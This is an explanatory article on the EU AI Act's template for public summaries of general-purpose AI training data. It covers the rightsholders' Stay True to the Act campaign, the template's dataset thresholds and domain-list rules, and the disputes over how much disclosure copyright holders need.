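# The Stay True to the Act campaign and the AI Act's template for summarising training data

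## The legal duty and what the campaign asked for

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's law on artificial intelligence. Article 53(1)(d) requires the provider of a general-purpose AI model to publish a summary of the content used to train the model. General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, can do many different tasks and fit into many products. The provider is the company or body that places such a model on the EU market. The European Commission published the template for this summary on 24 July 2025 in its *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025).

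European organisations of authors, performers, publishers and producers launched the Stay True to the Act campaign in May 2025, while officials were still drafting the template. The organisers feared that the Commission would accept a summary with too little detail to show whose work had been used to train a model.

### Training content and the opt-out

Training content is the text, images, sound, video and code from which a model learns. Much of it comes from the web. *Report Task Force on the implementation of the European regulation* (Bensamoun, Ferreira and Pascal, 2024), written for the council that advises the French culture minister on copyright, describes the usual sources: Common Crawl, which has copied web pages in bulk for years; ready-made collections such as LAION and Books3; and what users post on social media or type into a chatbot. Recent human work is especially valuable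 and also the most likely to be under copyright. OpenAI told a House of Lords committee that a model trained only on public-domain books and works more than a century old would not meet the needs of today's citizens.

A rightsholder, meaning anyone who owns copyright or a related right in a work, has little chance of finding out from outside whether a provider used it. The finished model consists of numerical parameters and contains no list of its training data. A model that can imitate a novelist may have learned from her novels, or from reviews and excerpts. Monitoring her own website will not help her much either, because other people post copies elsewhere. Some data suppliers also transcribe videos and sell the text as a dataset, according to the European Writers' Council (EWC, 2024). Bensamoun and colleagues judged proof of use "almost impossible" as matters stood. They saw evidence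 that when a rightsholder asks a provider, it responds by asking her to name the content and the place it was supposedly taken from, which is what she is trying to learn.

This matters because of how EU copyright law treats text and data mining, the automated analysis of digital material to find patterns. Copying a protected work normally requires permission, but the 2019 copyright directive made two exceptions for mining. Article 3 lets research organisations and cultural heritage institutions copy works for scientific research. Article 4 lets anyone copy works for any purpose, including commercial ones, as Wolters Kluwer's *The New Copyright Directive* explains, but it sets two conditions. The copier must have lawful access to the work, and the rightsholder must not have expressly reserved its use "in an appropriate manner, such as machine-readable means" for online content. That reservation,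 under Article 4(3), is the opt-out. Rightsholders who say nothing therefore permit the mining, but if they opt out, a provider needs authorisation, as the AI Act confirms in the European Commission's *Recital 105*.

The opt-out is unreliable in practice. The best-known method is robots.txt, a small file in which a website's owner asks crawlers, the programs that harvest pages, to stay away. Bensamoun and colleagues noted that some crawlers ignore it, and it does not protect copies on other people's sites. Metadata inside a file can stay with the work when it is copied, but no common standard existed. EWC added that around 13.5 million books in various formats predate the directive's application in 2021 and carry no machine-readable reservation. The writers also deny that the exception covers the training of generative AI, though the AI Act's explicit reference to the opt-out counts against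 their view. Either way, an opt-out is of little use to authors who cannot find out whether a provider obeyed it.

### Article 53(1)(d) and recital 107

The Act deals with copyright in two points, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 53*. Point (c) requires providers to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and in particular for identifying and respecting opt-outs. Point (d) requires them to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary about the content used for training", using the template. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from some of the article's documentation requirements, but not from these two duties.

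The article does not define "sufficiently detailed", but recital 107 gives some guidance. Recitals are the numbered paragraphs before the articles that set out the reasons for the law and help courts interpret it. Under recital 107, the summary should help parties with legitimate interests, including copyright holders, to "exercise and enforce their rights", but it should be "generally comprehensive in its scope instead of technically detailed" and take due account of trade secrets. The recital suggests, for example, listing the main data collections and describing the other sources in a narrative.

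How much a rightsholder learns depends on what the provider names:

- **Dataset-level disclosure** names the collections, such as Books3.
- **Source-level disclosure** names the websites or suppliers the content came from, such as a newspaper's domain.
- **Work-level disclosure** names the individual works, such as a particular novel with its title and author.

These differences matter a lot to a novelist. The name of a dataset helps her only if she can look inside it, which she cannot do if it is private. From a domain, she can learn that a crawler visited a site, but if the site holds thousands of books, she still does not know whether the crawler took hers. If the titles are listed, she can check for her own. A full web address, or URL, falls between source and work. It is nearly as good as a title for a news article with its own page, but it may be of little use for a song inside a large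 archive.

Some providers argued that the summary should describe training data only at the level of datasets. Bensamoun and colleagues report that these providers pointed to the reference to "main" collections in recital 107 and said that a list of harvested URLs would reveal a trade secret. The law firm Slaughter and May, in *How to train your GPAI model*, likewise took the recital to mean that a summary need not specify each copyrighted work. Bensamoun and colleagues replied in their French report that the recital mentions main collections only as an example. They argued that trade secrecy protects how a provider filters and processes its material, but does not prevent disclosure of what that material is. Some stakeholders also inferred from recital 108 that the summary could not list single works, because the recital has the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises providers,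 monitor compliance without a work-by-work assessment. Bensamoun and colleagues answered that this limits what the Office has to check but does not settle what a provider has to list.

They are right that an example cannot set a ceiling, but it is harder to derive a duty to list everything from that. The recital's example combines a partial list with a narrative, and the word "summary" has to mean something. The French reading, that it refers only to the omission of technical processes, is hard to support from the text. Even Bensamoun and colleagues did not ask for the titles of scraped material, because a provider cannot list names it does not have. They asked for URLs with the dates of harvesting, plus identifiers where these existed. The Act thus left the Commission considerable discretion, which made the template worth contesting.

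Both camps had already taken part in a consultation in the summer of 2024, which drew about 430 responses. The European AI Office summarised the responses in slides for stakeholders on 17 January 2025, *Template for summary of training data* (2025). Providers opposed disclosing concrete works or URLs, while rightsholders and non-governmental organisations wanted "work-by-work disclosure" of all sources. The Office also used the kitchen metaphor: "disclose the ingredients but not the secret recipe". But under its draft, providers would list large datasets and, for scraped content, the top 10% of internet domain names for each type of data. A list of domains and a list of titles could both be called lists of ingredients, so the metaphor settles less of the dispute than both sides supposed.

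### From the joint statement to the campaign

Rightsholders had been pressing for a say in the template since Parliament voted on the Act. In March 2024 a group of them, including the audiovisual producers' association CEPI, asked for formal and direct involvement in drafting it (CEPI, 2024). Twenty-four organisations wrote to EU politicians and governments on 29 October 2024, saying that the Act's copyright duties "must be made meaningful" (IMPALA, *Joint letter of creators and rightholders organisations*, 2024).

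The dispute that produced the campaign was mostly about a different document, the voluntary code of practice that providers may sign to show that they meet their duties under the Act. The third draft, written by independent experts, appeared on 11 March 2025 (European Commission, *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published*, 2025). Thirty-nine organisations rejected it on 28 March, writing that "No Code would be better than the fundamentally flawed third draft" (European Visual Artists, *Joint statement by a coalition of authors, performers and other rightsholders*, 2025).

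The signatories objected that the draft in several places asked providers only for "reasonable efforts" to comply with copyright law. They also objected that it weakened the checks providers would have to make on datasets bought or borrowed from others, treated robots.txt as the only opt-out method providers had to recognise, and dropped a requirement to be open about how they handled reservations. The signatories said much less about the template. They called for an "effective" one, said that meaningful disclosure would take "little technical or financial effort", and warned providers against using trade secret law to hide infringements. They did not say what level of disclosure they wanted from providers.

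In reply, the Commission told Meyer that the code was a compromise and that it would judge the final draft (*Publishers, journalists, and film producers attack 'fundamentally flawed' plan*, 2025). Not everyone outside the industry thought the draft was too soft. *A planned code of practice would reinforce the EU's artificial intelligence copyright* (2025), published by the Brussels think tank Bruegel three days before the joint statement, criticised the same text as "still unnecessarily restrictive on copyright".

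According to EVA, the same organisations formed a task force after the statement and developed a communication campaign with the hashtag #StayTrueToTheAct. The businesses in the coalition included IFPI, which represents some 8,000 record companies; FIAPF, for film producers; the Federation of European Publishers (FEP), for book publishers; and the European Publishers Council (EPC), for the heads of 27 media groups. The creators' bodies included GESAC, whose 32 member societies manage the rights of more than 1.2 million authors and composers, and ECSA, an alliance of composers and songwriters. Unions of actors, musicians and journalists had also signed the March statement. The members' interests differed in some respects. EWC, for instance, had insisted that the right to opt out belongs first to authors, whose contracts generally never gave anyone the right to license AI training.

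The campaign launched publicly on 20 May 2025 with a first round of social media posts and an event at the European Parliament. Two members of the Parliament, Brando Benifei of Italy and Michael McNamara of Ireland, hosted the event. Caroline Sutton, head of the academic publishers' association STM, moderated a panel that included Olivier Nusse of Universal Music France and Björn Ulvaeus of ABBA, who is president of CISAC, the confederation of authors' societies, according to STM's *Stay True to the (AI) Act*. Some speakers addressed the template directly. Anne-Sylvie Bameule, who runs the French publishing house Actes Sud, attacked "fake AI transparency as currently proposed by the European Commission", Publishers Weekly reported.

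### How much detail they wanted

The campaign's three public asks were far more general than that. SAA (2025), the Society of Audiovisual Authors, set them out on the day of the launch:

1. *Protect copyright and innovation.* Creators, if they are to create, "must have rights to keep control of how their work is used" and to "be remunerated for such use".
2. *Transparency.* Any AI system using creative work "must be transparent and comply with existing copyright rules".
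3. *Growing together.* The Union "should foster an environment where the creative market and AI can both thrive".

None of the campaign's requests mentions the template, a dataset, a domain or a title. A provider could publish a list of its five largest datasets and claim to be transparent. The campaign's public text is therefore not evidence that the coalition as a whole demanded disclosure of individual works, and that demand has to be traced to particular members.

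EWC stated the demand most fully, eight months before the campaign began. It wanted providers to document "What-Where-When": every title with its copyright information and format, the place of first collection, and the date and time. It argued that because authors have to declare an opt-out for every work, providers should also record their use work by work. The premise is too strong, since a robots.txt file can opt out a whole website at once, and if content appears only on that site, its owner would learn a good deal from seeing the domain listed. The argument is much stronger for books, because copies circulate outside any page their authors control.

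Journalists made the same criticism of the January draft. Hanna Möllers, a lawyer at the German Journalists' Association, objected that it did not require providers to give evidence for each work and would not help authors in court. The European Federation of Journalists, her association's umbrella organisation, published her criticism in *No concessions to Big Tech* and called for comprehensive transparency. At the Parliament event, Jesús Badenes, head of Planeta's book business in Spain, asked for "strong and full transparency requirements about all works used", according to Publishers Weekly. Creators for Europe United, a German initiative separate from the campaign, had just gathered 10,000 signatures for a letter with a similar demand.

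Other members described the result they needed and left the method open. FEP, FIAPF and several more also belong to Creativity Works!, an older coalition of cultural industries. In *Creative & cultural sectors signal profound concerns* (12 May 2025), the coalition complained that the draft did not give rightsholders enough information "to assess whether their content has been used for training". URLs might be enough for much of the press, but for most books, films and recordings, rightsholders would need something close to a list of titles.

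On 15 July 2025 more than 30 musicians joined the campaign by releasing video messages to EU policymakers, which IFPI's *European artists unite in powerful campaign* (2025) publicised the next day. Rodrigues, in *Portuguese artists launch European movement for more regulation of artificial Intelligence*, counted 17 Portuguese musicians among them. Justyna Steczkowska, Poland's Eurovision entrant that year, wanted artists to be able to find out whether developers had trained AI on their work, and to refuse. She asked the Commission simply to implement the law. IFPI described that law as requiring developers "to disclose the content used to train their models", but Article 53(1)(d) requires only a summary of that content. The Commission published its template for the summary on 24 July.

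## What the template makes a provider disclose

The AI Office took about a year to draft the template. After the consultation of summer 2024, it presented a preliminary version on 17 January 2025 to people working on the code of practice and gave them two weeks to comment. The European Commission says the final version takes account of comments from 111 stakeholders, including providers, rightsholders' organisations, academics and public authorities. Officials also discussed a draft with a subgroup of the AI Board, on which the member states sit, and with a working group of the European Parliament. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), who devised a way of grading public summaries, noted in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* that the last stage of drafting took place in private. They could not find out why the Commission had included some fields and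 left out others.

In its January version of the template, the European AI Office wanted providers to state how much data came from each kind of source, so readers could have seen how much of a model's text was licensed and how much was scraped. The final template requires only a total for each type of content, in very broad bands. The January version would also have made providers name any private dataset, other than those licensed from rightsholders, that made up more than 5% of its category. Now they have to name such datasets only if the public already knows about them. The final template also drops a separate field on removing opted-out works after collection.

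Overall, providers gained more from the revision than rightsholders did, but some changes require providers to disclose more. The threshold for naming a public dataset fell from 5% to 3%, and providers must now give information about unreleased models whose output they used for training.

Providers have to use the finished template, a six-page form. It covers all content used at every stage of training, from the first large run to later fine-tuning, whether or not the content is under copyright. It doesn't cover material that a model looks up while answering a question, unless the model also learns from it. Nearly every part ends with an optional box for disclosing more than the minimum, including individual works.

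### General information about the model

In Section 1 of the template, the provider gives its contact details, the exact version of the model, the date it placed the model on the EU market, and the name of any existing general-purpose model that it modified. A provider from outside the EU also names its EU representative. The provider ticks the types of content it used and chooses one of three size bands for each. Text is measured in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

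| Type of content | Lowest band | Middle band | Highest band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Under 1 billion tokens | 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens | Over 10 trillion tokens |
| Images | Under 1 million | 1 million to 1 billion | Over 1 billion |
| Audio | Under 10,000 hours | 10,000 to 1 million hours | Over 1 million hours |
| Video | Under 10,000 hours | 10,000 to 1 million hours | Over 1 million hours |

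The upper limit of the middle band for text is 10,000 times the lower limit, so two providers could tick the same box even if one used a thousand times as much text as the other. The totals cover the cleaned data from all sources combined. Providers may leave out datasets that keep changing, and for text they may give an approximate figure in another unit instead.

The provider also describes what kinds of content the data included. The template gives examples such as fiction, press publications, musical recordings and films, but the answer is free text. In January the Office had proposed checklists with separate boxes for categories such as literature, news and music, so every provider would have had to answer the same questions. With free text, a novelist cannot count on finding fiction mentioned separately.

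The remaining fields cover the languages in the data, especially the EU's official ones, and the month in which the provider last collected data. The provider must also state whether it keeps training the model on new data after that month. It needs to describe regional or demographic characteristics only where the information is relevant and readily available.

### Public and private datasets

Section 2 deals with the sources, and the level of detail depends heavily on how the provider obtained the content.

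| Source | The provider must name | It need only describe | It may leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public datasets | Those above the 3% threshold | The other datasets, in general terms | The size of each dataset |
| Data licensed by rightsholders | Nothing | The types of content, such as text or video | The licensors and the amount |
| Other private datasets | The main ones, if publicly known | The content of the others | The names of the others, and all suppliers |
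| Scraped websites | Its crawlers and the top 10% of domains | The kinds of site and content | The other domains |
| User data | Nothing | The products that collected it | The amount |
| Synthetic data | The general-purpose models on the market that generated it | Any other models that generated it | The amount |
| Other sources | Nothing | The sources and the data | The amount |

None of these rows requires the title of a single work, because the Commission considered that this would go beyond a "summary".

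A public dataset is a collection that someone else compiled and that anyone can download for free. The template expressly includes snapshots of Common Crawl, and it contains a warning that freely available content may still be subject to rights. For each large dataset, the provider gives the name and a link. If it used only part of the dataset, it also explains in general terms how it selected that part.

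A dataset counts as large if it holds more than 3% of all the public data of any one type that the provider used. Suppose a provider trained its model on 10 trillion tokens of text from public datasets. The threshold would be 300 billion tokens, and at most 33 datasets could exceed it, since 34 would add up to more than 102% of the total. If the text came from 200 datasets of 50 billion tokens each, every dataset would hold 0.5% of it, and the provider would not have to name any of them.

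Collections of books can easily fall below the threshold. Suppose one of this provider's datasets contains 200,000 novels of 100,000 tokens each. Those 20 billion tokens are 0.2% of the public text, so the provider may describe the collection without naming it. The collection would need more than 3 million such novels to exceed the threshold. Because the threshold rises with the amount of public text a provider uses, a smaller provider that used only 500 billion tokens of it would have a threshold of 15 billion and would have to name the same collection.

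The digital-policy think tank Open Future and the Mozilla Foundation raised several objections to the original 5% threshold in *Our feedback on the first outline for the AI training data template* (2025). A provider could split Common Crawl by language or country until every piece fell below the threshold. A single threshold for all types of content would also favour disclosure of video and image datasets over text, which takes up much less space. The final template addresses both problems by requiring providers to measure each dataset without splitting it and to apply the 3% threshold to each type of content separately.

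Open Future had also pointed out that nobody can check a threshold without a full list of datasets. The Commission's template still does not require providers to publish a full list or the size of any dataset, so outsiders cannot tell whether a provider was right to leave one out. They have to rely on the AI Office, which may verify the summary.

Private data is subject to much lighter rules. If a provider has a commercial licence from rightsholders or their representatives, such as collecting societies, it ticks "yes" and selects the types of content. The Commission's reason is that the rightsholders already know about the contract because they are parties to it. A publisher that signed a deal does know about it, but an author whose books the publisher licensed may not.

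Other private datasets include those bought from data brokers or taken from closed databases without a commercial licence from the rightsholders. The provider must name the "main" ones "if publicly known", but the template defines neither expression. If neither the supplier nor the provider has disclosed a dataset, the provider can describe it by type of content, language and general nature, for example as copyright-protected text, without identifying the supplier. This is a serious gap for rightsholders, because undisclosed sales are the uses they are least likely to discover on their own.

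### Scraped websites and the top 10%

The rules on scraping apply to content that the provider, or someone working on its behalf, collected online. The provider must name its crawlers and give their purposes and the months in which it collected data. It must also describe how the crawlers behave, for instance whether they respect robots.txt, paywalls and password protection, and give a comprehensive description of the content and the kinds of sites, such as news sites, forums or streaming platforms. Website owners who keep server logs can search them for visits by the named crawlers.

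The provider then lists the "most relevant" domains from which it used content, giving only the main part of each address, such as example.com. If an author's blog is on a subdomain of a large hosting platform, the list will show the platform and not the blog.

If a provider scraped one million domains and used content from all of them, it would rank them by the size of the content scraped and publish the top 10%, or 100,000 names. It could leave the other 900,000 off the list, though the Commission recommends that providers voluntarily answer rightsholders' requests about them.

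A small or medium-sized company lists the top 5% of domains or the top 1,000, whichever is fewer. If it scraped the same million domains, it would list only 1,000, or 0.1% of the total, because 5% would be 50,000. The cap applies only above 20,000 domains, so a start-up that scraped 8,000 would list 400. In January the Office had proposed denying this concession to models with systemic risk, the Act's category for the most capable models, but the final template has no such exception.

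This calculation assumes that "top 10%" means a tenth of the domains. But under the template, the top 10% is "determined by the size of the content scraped", and a provider might read this as the largest domains that together hold a tenth of the content. If the 40 largest of the million domains held 10% of the content, the provider would publish 40 names instead of 100,000.

Such concentration is plausible. According to Hugging Face's *EU Training Data Transparency*, the 20 largest domains in Google DeepMind's MassiveWeb dataset held 15% of its data. The 14 largest must have held at least 14/20 of that share, or 10.5% of the dataset. A provider could therefore satisfy the narrower reading for that dataset by listing 14 or fewer domain names.

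The wider reading is much better. The European Commission's FAQ describes the list as "the top 10% of all domains that have been scraped from the internet" and does not mention a share of the content. *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure of AI Training Data*, a summary by the law firm WilmerHale, also refers to the top 10% of domain names used. The rule for small companies supports this reading too, because it gives 5% of all domain names alongside a fixed number of domain names. On this reading, size only determines how the provider ranks the sites.

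That leaves open how to rank them. Two weeks after the template's publication, *EU's core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that it was unclear whether providers should take the top 10% for each type of content or for all types together, and how they should measure size. Bertuzzi warned that the vague wording could encourage companies to limit disclosure. The January version had specified a list for each type, but the final version calls for one "in a representative manner across all modalities where applicable" (modalities are types of content).

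Suppose 900,000 of the invented provider's domains supplied only text and 100,000 supplied video. If the provider made a separate list for each type, it would name 90,000 text sites and 10,000 video sites. If it ranked all of them together by file size, the video sites could fill all 100,000 places, and none of the text-only newspapers would appear. The word "representative" should rule this out, but the template does not explain how to balance the types.

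The list also does not show how much content came from each site. Open Future (2024) had proposed a weighted list of the top 5% or 100,000 domains for each type of data. The Commission chose a higher percentage but required no weights, so a site that supplied millions of pages can look the same as one that barely made the list.

The most important limit is that a provider that takes its web pages from Common Crawl does not have to list their domains. It reports the archive as a public dataset and gives its name and a link. A newspaper can look for its own pages in the archive, but it will not learn whether the provider kept them or filtered them out. Two providers could therefore train on the same article and disclose different information, depending on who ran the crawler.

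### User data, synthetic data and other sources

Providers state, yes or no, whether they trained the model on users' interactions with it and whether they trained it on user data from their other products. If they used data from other products, such as email services or social media, they describe those products in general terms and state the types of content. Data that users licensed commercially belongs under licensed data, and the template excludes customer data used to fine-tune a model for a specific purpose. A musician who posts her songs on a provider's video platform may learn that the provider trained on data from the platform, but not whether it used her songs.

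Synthetic data is output that the provider, or someone acting for it, generated with another AI model for training. One common use is distillation, in which a model is trained on a stronger model's answers. If the stronger model is a general-purpose model on the market, the provider names it and links to its public summary where one exists. Using AI to clean or label data, such as writing captions for photographs, does not count as generating synthetic data.

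The template requires information about unreleased models used to generate synthetic training data, including a general description of what those models were trained on. Otherwise, a provider could avoid disclosure by training an unreleased model on a library of novels, having it generate text, and training the released model on that text alone. The provider must give the description, which does not have to list the novels, only if it knows what the data was, and only as far as rightsholders and others need the description to exercise their rights or to prevent circumvention.

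The last category covers everything else, including material from offline sources, answers written by people the provider hired, and printed works the provider digitised. A company that buys and scans books can therefore meet the requirement with a narrative description, and there is no size above which it must name a collection. This matters to book authors because scanning a book leaves no trace on any website.

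### Opt-outs and illegal content

Section 3 concerns what the provider did to keep certain material out of the training data. The provider first states whether it has signed the code of practice, which includes commitments on opt-outs. It also describes the measures it took before and during collection to respect opt-outs, including the technical methods it recognised. If it obtained datasets from others, it describes their measures where applicable. The template encourages providers to add a summary of their copyright policy, or a link to one, if they have made it public, but doesn't require this.

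A rightsholder can use the answer to see whether the provider recognised the method she chose. If she relied on metadata in her files and the provider mentions only robots.txt, she has reason to suspect that the provider missed her reservation. But she cannot tell whether the provider's system worked in her case. Mondaq's *EU releases AI training data template* points out that no mechanism exists for independently verifying that providers identified and respected opt-outs, and that providers do not have to disclose how they filtered reserved works out of scraped material.

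The provider also gives a general description of how it avoided or removed content that is illegal under EU law, for instance with blacklists, keywords or automatic classifiers. The template mentions child sexual abuse material, terrorist content and the unauthorised use of protected works. The January version referred to "unwanted" content and let providers decide what that meant, which Open Future criticised. The reference to EU law leaves them less discretion. The template calls measures against illegal content "advisable" where such content is likely but does not prescribe any, and providers need not reveal their internal methods in detail.

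### Modified models, updates and publication

The European Commission (2025) treats a company that adapts someone else's model as a provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rough test, the modification must use more than a third of the computing used to train the original. If the company cannot know or estimate the original figure, it uses a third of a fixed number of operations instead. That number is normally 10<sup>23</sup>, which the Commission's guidelines give as a rough sign that a model is general-purpose. If the original has systemic risk, the number is 10<sup>25</sup>, above which the Act presumes that a model matches the most advanced ones. The Commission accepts that few modifications may currently qualify, so most companies that fine-tune another company's model do not have to publish a summary.

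A company that does qualify reports only the content it used for the modification. It names the original model and links to that model's summary if one is available. This avoids duplication but works only if the original has a summary. Blankvoort and colleagues found that the summary for SmolLM3, a model from the AI company Hugging Face, gave no details of the earlier model SmolLM3 was based on. They were unsure what the law requires in such a case and suggested adding a field where providers would have to justify a missing summary.

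The Commission counts all versions that a provider develops from the same large training run as one model, even if the provider sells them under new names. Models or versions can share a summary if its content would be identical for each, but the summary must list them all. If the content differs, the summary for each later version may cover just the additional data, with a link to the original's summary. Readers may therefore need several summaries to see all the training data disclosed for one product.

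Providers must update a summary when they train the model on additional data that changes what the summary should contain. They do this at six-month intervals, or earlier if the new data requires a "materially significant" update. A provider that adds a few minor datasets can wait for the next interval, but one that adds a huge new archive of films should probably update at once. Each version carries a date and links to previous versions.

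For models on the market before 2 August 2025, the template lets a provider leave gaps if, despite its best efforts, it cannot supply information that is missing or disproportionately hard to retrieve. The provider must state and justify the gaps.

The provider must publish the summary by the time the model goes on the EU market. The summary must appear in a clearly visible place on the provider's official website and alongside the model wherever the provider distributes it publicly, such as on a model download platform. There is no central register, so Blankvoort and colleagues had to look for summaries through search engines, model repositories, companies' legal pages and technical reports. They recommended that the AI Office set up a single portal for all summaries.

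## Why rightsholders call the template inadequate, and the replies

Six days after the Commission published the template, 40 organisations of authors, performers, publishers, producers and journalists rejected it in IFPI's *Joint statement by a broad coalition of rightsholders* (2025). The signatories included the main organisations behind the Stay True to the Act campaign, along with news agencies, picture libraries, voice actors and an alliance against audiovisual piracy. They also rejected the code of practice and the Commission's guidelines for providers.

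The signatories said the template would not give "sufficient" transparency about most of the works used in training, and they called the outcome "a betrayal of the EU AI Act's objectives". They asked the Commission to revisit the whole package and the Parliament and member states to challenge how it had been drawn up. But they did not mention any field of the template, so it was unclear which parts they wanted changed.

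Rightsholders also complained that the Commission had largely ignored the people the rules were meant to protect. The history supports their view that the rules were meant to protect them. *Sufficiently detailed* (Warso, Gahntz and Keller, 2024) traces the duty to summarise training data to amendments that the Parliament proposed after creators' organisations raised concerns. But the Commission says that researchers, companies that build products on a model, and people whose personal data providers have used also have a legitimate interest.

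### The Danish objections

The Danish Rights Alliance, which enforces copyright for Danish publishers, producers and music authors, uses Books3, a dataset of pirated books, as its test case in *EU transparency obligations for AI providers have come into force* (2025). Meta trained its first Llama model on about 4.7 terabytes of public text, of which Books3 made up at most 85 gigabytes, or about 1.8%. That is below the 3% threshold, so Meta could release the same model today without naming Books3. The alliance had asked the Commission to abolish the threshold, and it expects the same problem with almost every provider because nearly all of them use Common Crawl.

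The alliance's second objection is that ranking domains by size favours sites in English, Spanish and other widely spoken languages. This is plausible for small Danish sites, but the alliance gives no figures, and a national newspaper could well be among the largest 10% of a million domains.

The alliance also feared that a provider downloading a pirate library such as LibGen would report it under "other sources", where a narrative description is enough. Under the template's wording, that would be a mistake, because the category is only for data that fits nowhere else. If the provider scraped the library's website, the domain would probably rank high enough to be listed. If it treated the library as a public dataset, the 3% threshold would apply.

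Danish rightsholders ran their own part of the campaign from 8 to 18 September 2025, ending on the day of a culture ministry conference on copyright and AI. In the Danish Rights Alliance's *The Danish EU Presidency should ensure that the EU AI Act provides* (2025), they called on Danish politicians to press the Commission to revise the template and the code. Denmark held the presidency of the Council of the EU at the time, which gave it influence over the agenda but no power to amend a Commission template. Still, this request was more specific than the campaign's three general requests, which IFPI's *European artists unite in powerful video campaign urging policymakers* (2025) had repeated in August.

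### One novel, four routes

To test the criticism, suppose a Danish novelist and her publisher have both opted out on their websites. A provider trains a model on her novel anyway, then completes every field of the template correctly. What she can learn from it depends on how the provider obtained the novel.

Perhaps a reader posted the text on a forum and Common Crawl copied the page. The provider names the Common Crawl snapshot and links to it. The novelist can look up web addresses in the archive, but she has to know about the forum first. Even if she finds the page, she can't tell whether the provider filtered it out.

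The provider's own crawler may also have taken the novel from a small e-book site that ranks 400,000th among a million scraped domains. The novelist then learns the crawler's name, the months of collection and the kinds of site it visited. The e-book site is not on the list. Its owner could look for the crawler in the server logs, but the novelist has no access to them.

A data broker might have sold the provider a bundle of e-books that neither company has mentioned in public. A rightsholder reading the summary would learn that the provider obtained private text, that some of it was under copyright, and what languages it was in. That description fits a great many books, so she couldn't tell whether hers were in the bundle or identify the broker.

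Finally, the novel might be in a free public collection that holds less than 3% of the provider's public text. The provider describes the collection in general terms and leaves out its name. This omission hurts her especially, because anyone can download the collection, and if she knew its name she could search it for her novel.

A newspaper publisher whose domain is on the list is in a much better position. The provider has to list only domains whose content it used for training, so the publisher knows that its site was used. Suppose the provider collected data from March 2025 to February 2026, and the publisher had blocked the crawler since January 2025 and sold no licence. The publisher then has good grounds for a complaint, or at least for opening negotiations. If it blocked the crawler only in September 2025, it can't tell from the list whether the provider crawled its site after the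 block, because the provider gives one period for all its crawling and no date for each site.

The Star's *EU transparency rules for general-purpose AI take effect* (2025) reports that the German group Initiative Urheberrecht considered the rules ineffective without a requirement to name specific datasets or domains. Taken literally, this is wrong because providers must name both, but the complaint is fair for small sites, private datasets and small public collections.

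### The Commission's reasons

The European Commission gives two main reasons for not requiring more detail. It argues that listing individual works would go beyond the Act, which requires "just a 'summary'". It says it also had to protect trade secrets, so it required specific details only where people need them to exercise their rights meaningfully.

The first reason is a good answer to anyone who demands a list of every title. It is a weaker answer to the novelist, for whom the name of a dataset would be enough, because a document that named every public dataset would still be a summary of the content.

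Trade secrets are harder to assess. EU law protects information that is secret, has commercial value because it is secret, and has an owner who takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. Open Future's *Advancing Training Data Transparency in the EU AI Act* (2024) objects that websites anyone can visit and datasets anyone can download are not secret. That is true of each site or dataset, but the legal definition, which Bensamoun and colleagues quote, also covers information that is secret "as a body". A provider's choice of a million sites could qualify even if every site is public. Open Future also says that information about sources would help start-ups find and license good data, which more or less concedes that a full list has commercial value.

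Its better argument is that the trade secrets directive allows EU law to require disclosure in the public interest, so the Commission could have asked for more disclosure if it thought rightsholders needed it.

Secrecy is a weak justification for the 3% threshold. The Commission says it can require more detail about public datasets because they are public. Naming the small ones would also take little work, since a provider has to measure each dataset to find out which exceed 3% and so already has the list. The case for secrecy is stronger with private datasets, where the supplier may have a legitimate interest in confidentiality, but secrecy also hides sales of works whose owners never agreed to the sale.

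### Asking the provider

For domains not on the list, the Commission recommends that providers act in good faith and tell rightsholders, on request, whether they scraped and used content from particular sites. A small Danish publisher could then ask about its own domain, and a provider that answered would largely meet the alliance's objection about small languages.

The recommendation would help the novelist much less. It does not extend to private datasets or small public collections, and she would have to name the e-book site's domain, which she may not know. Bensamoun and colleagues had already criticised providers for making rightsholders name the source. Read strictly, the notice also leaves out pirated copies, because it refers to works that rightsholders "have made available" on specific domains. The European Commission's *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution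 on copyright* (2026) uses wider wording, covering protected works "available on specific internet domains".

The larger weakness is that providers can refuse. The Commission set no deadline or penalty, and a provider that answers "yes" may give evidence to someone about to sue it. The Commission points out that rightsholders can also try mediation or go to court under Article 8 of the 2004 directive on enforcing intellectual property rights. That article allows a court to order disclosure in infringement proceedings if the claimant makes a justified and proportionate request. But an author with no sign that a provider used her book would struggle to justify such a request.

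### What the industry wanted

Technology companies had pressed for a less demanding template. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), whose members include leading AI developers, presented its own in *AI Transparency* (2025), three days before the AI Office showed its draft. Providers would have disclosed the types of data they used (such as podcasts or books), the main sources, and how they selected and used the data. The description of a main source could be as general as "the scraping of public websites". The association wanted any measures to be "technically reasonable and proportionate" and warned the EU against setting standards in isolation.

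In an earlier position paper, which Open Future quotes, CCIA argued that providers' trade secrets must be safeguarded "at all costs". The Act requires only that the summary take "due account" of them. CCIA also described the exact content used for training as very sensitive information, but no version of the Commission's template required providers to publish that content.

The final template requires more than CCIA proposed, notably the names of crawlers and the list of domains. Piracy Monitor's *EU’s AI Code of Practice obligations seem to favor platform providers* reports that companies also complained of an inordinate burden, but they were objecting to the draft code and its rules on opt-outs and complaints. When the template appeared, Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, presented it as help for providers and called it "an easy-to-use document", PYMNTS reported.

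### Two more demanding designs

The blueprint that Open Future and the Mozilla Foundation published in June 2024 and the French report of December 2024 both show what a stricter template could have looked like.

Bensamoun and colleagues proposed basing the level of detail on legal risk. For works in the public domain or under a free licence, general information would be enough. For everything else, a provider would list the address of each page it harvested, with the date, and document its datasets, including identifiers such as ISBNs where available. If it could not separate free from protected content, the stricter rules would apply to the whole dataset. Each summary would also name a contact point, so that rightsholders could request more information under a confidentiality agreement. The French proposal was close to the Commission's position on licensed data, since a provider would disclose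 that it had agreements, and in which sector, but not with whom.

Open Future designed its blueprint for researchers and people concerned about privacy as well as for rightsholders. It wanted exact sizes, more about licensed data, and technical detail on how providers filter, anonymise and label their data. Open Future's *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* (2025) says the Commission adopted the blueprint's categories of sources and its account of legitimate interests, but reduced the level of detail.

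| How the novel reached the model | Commission's template | French design | Open Future's design |
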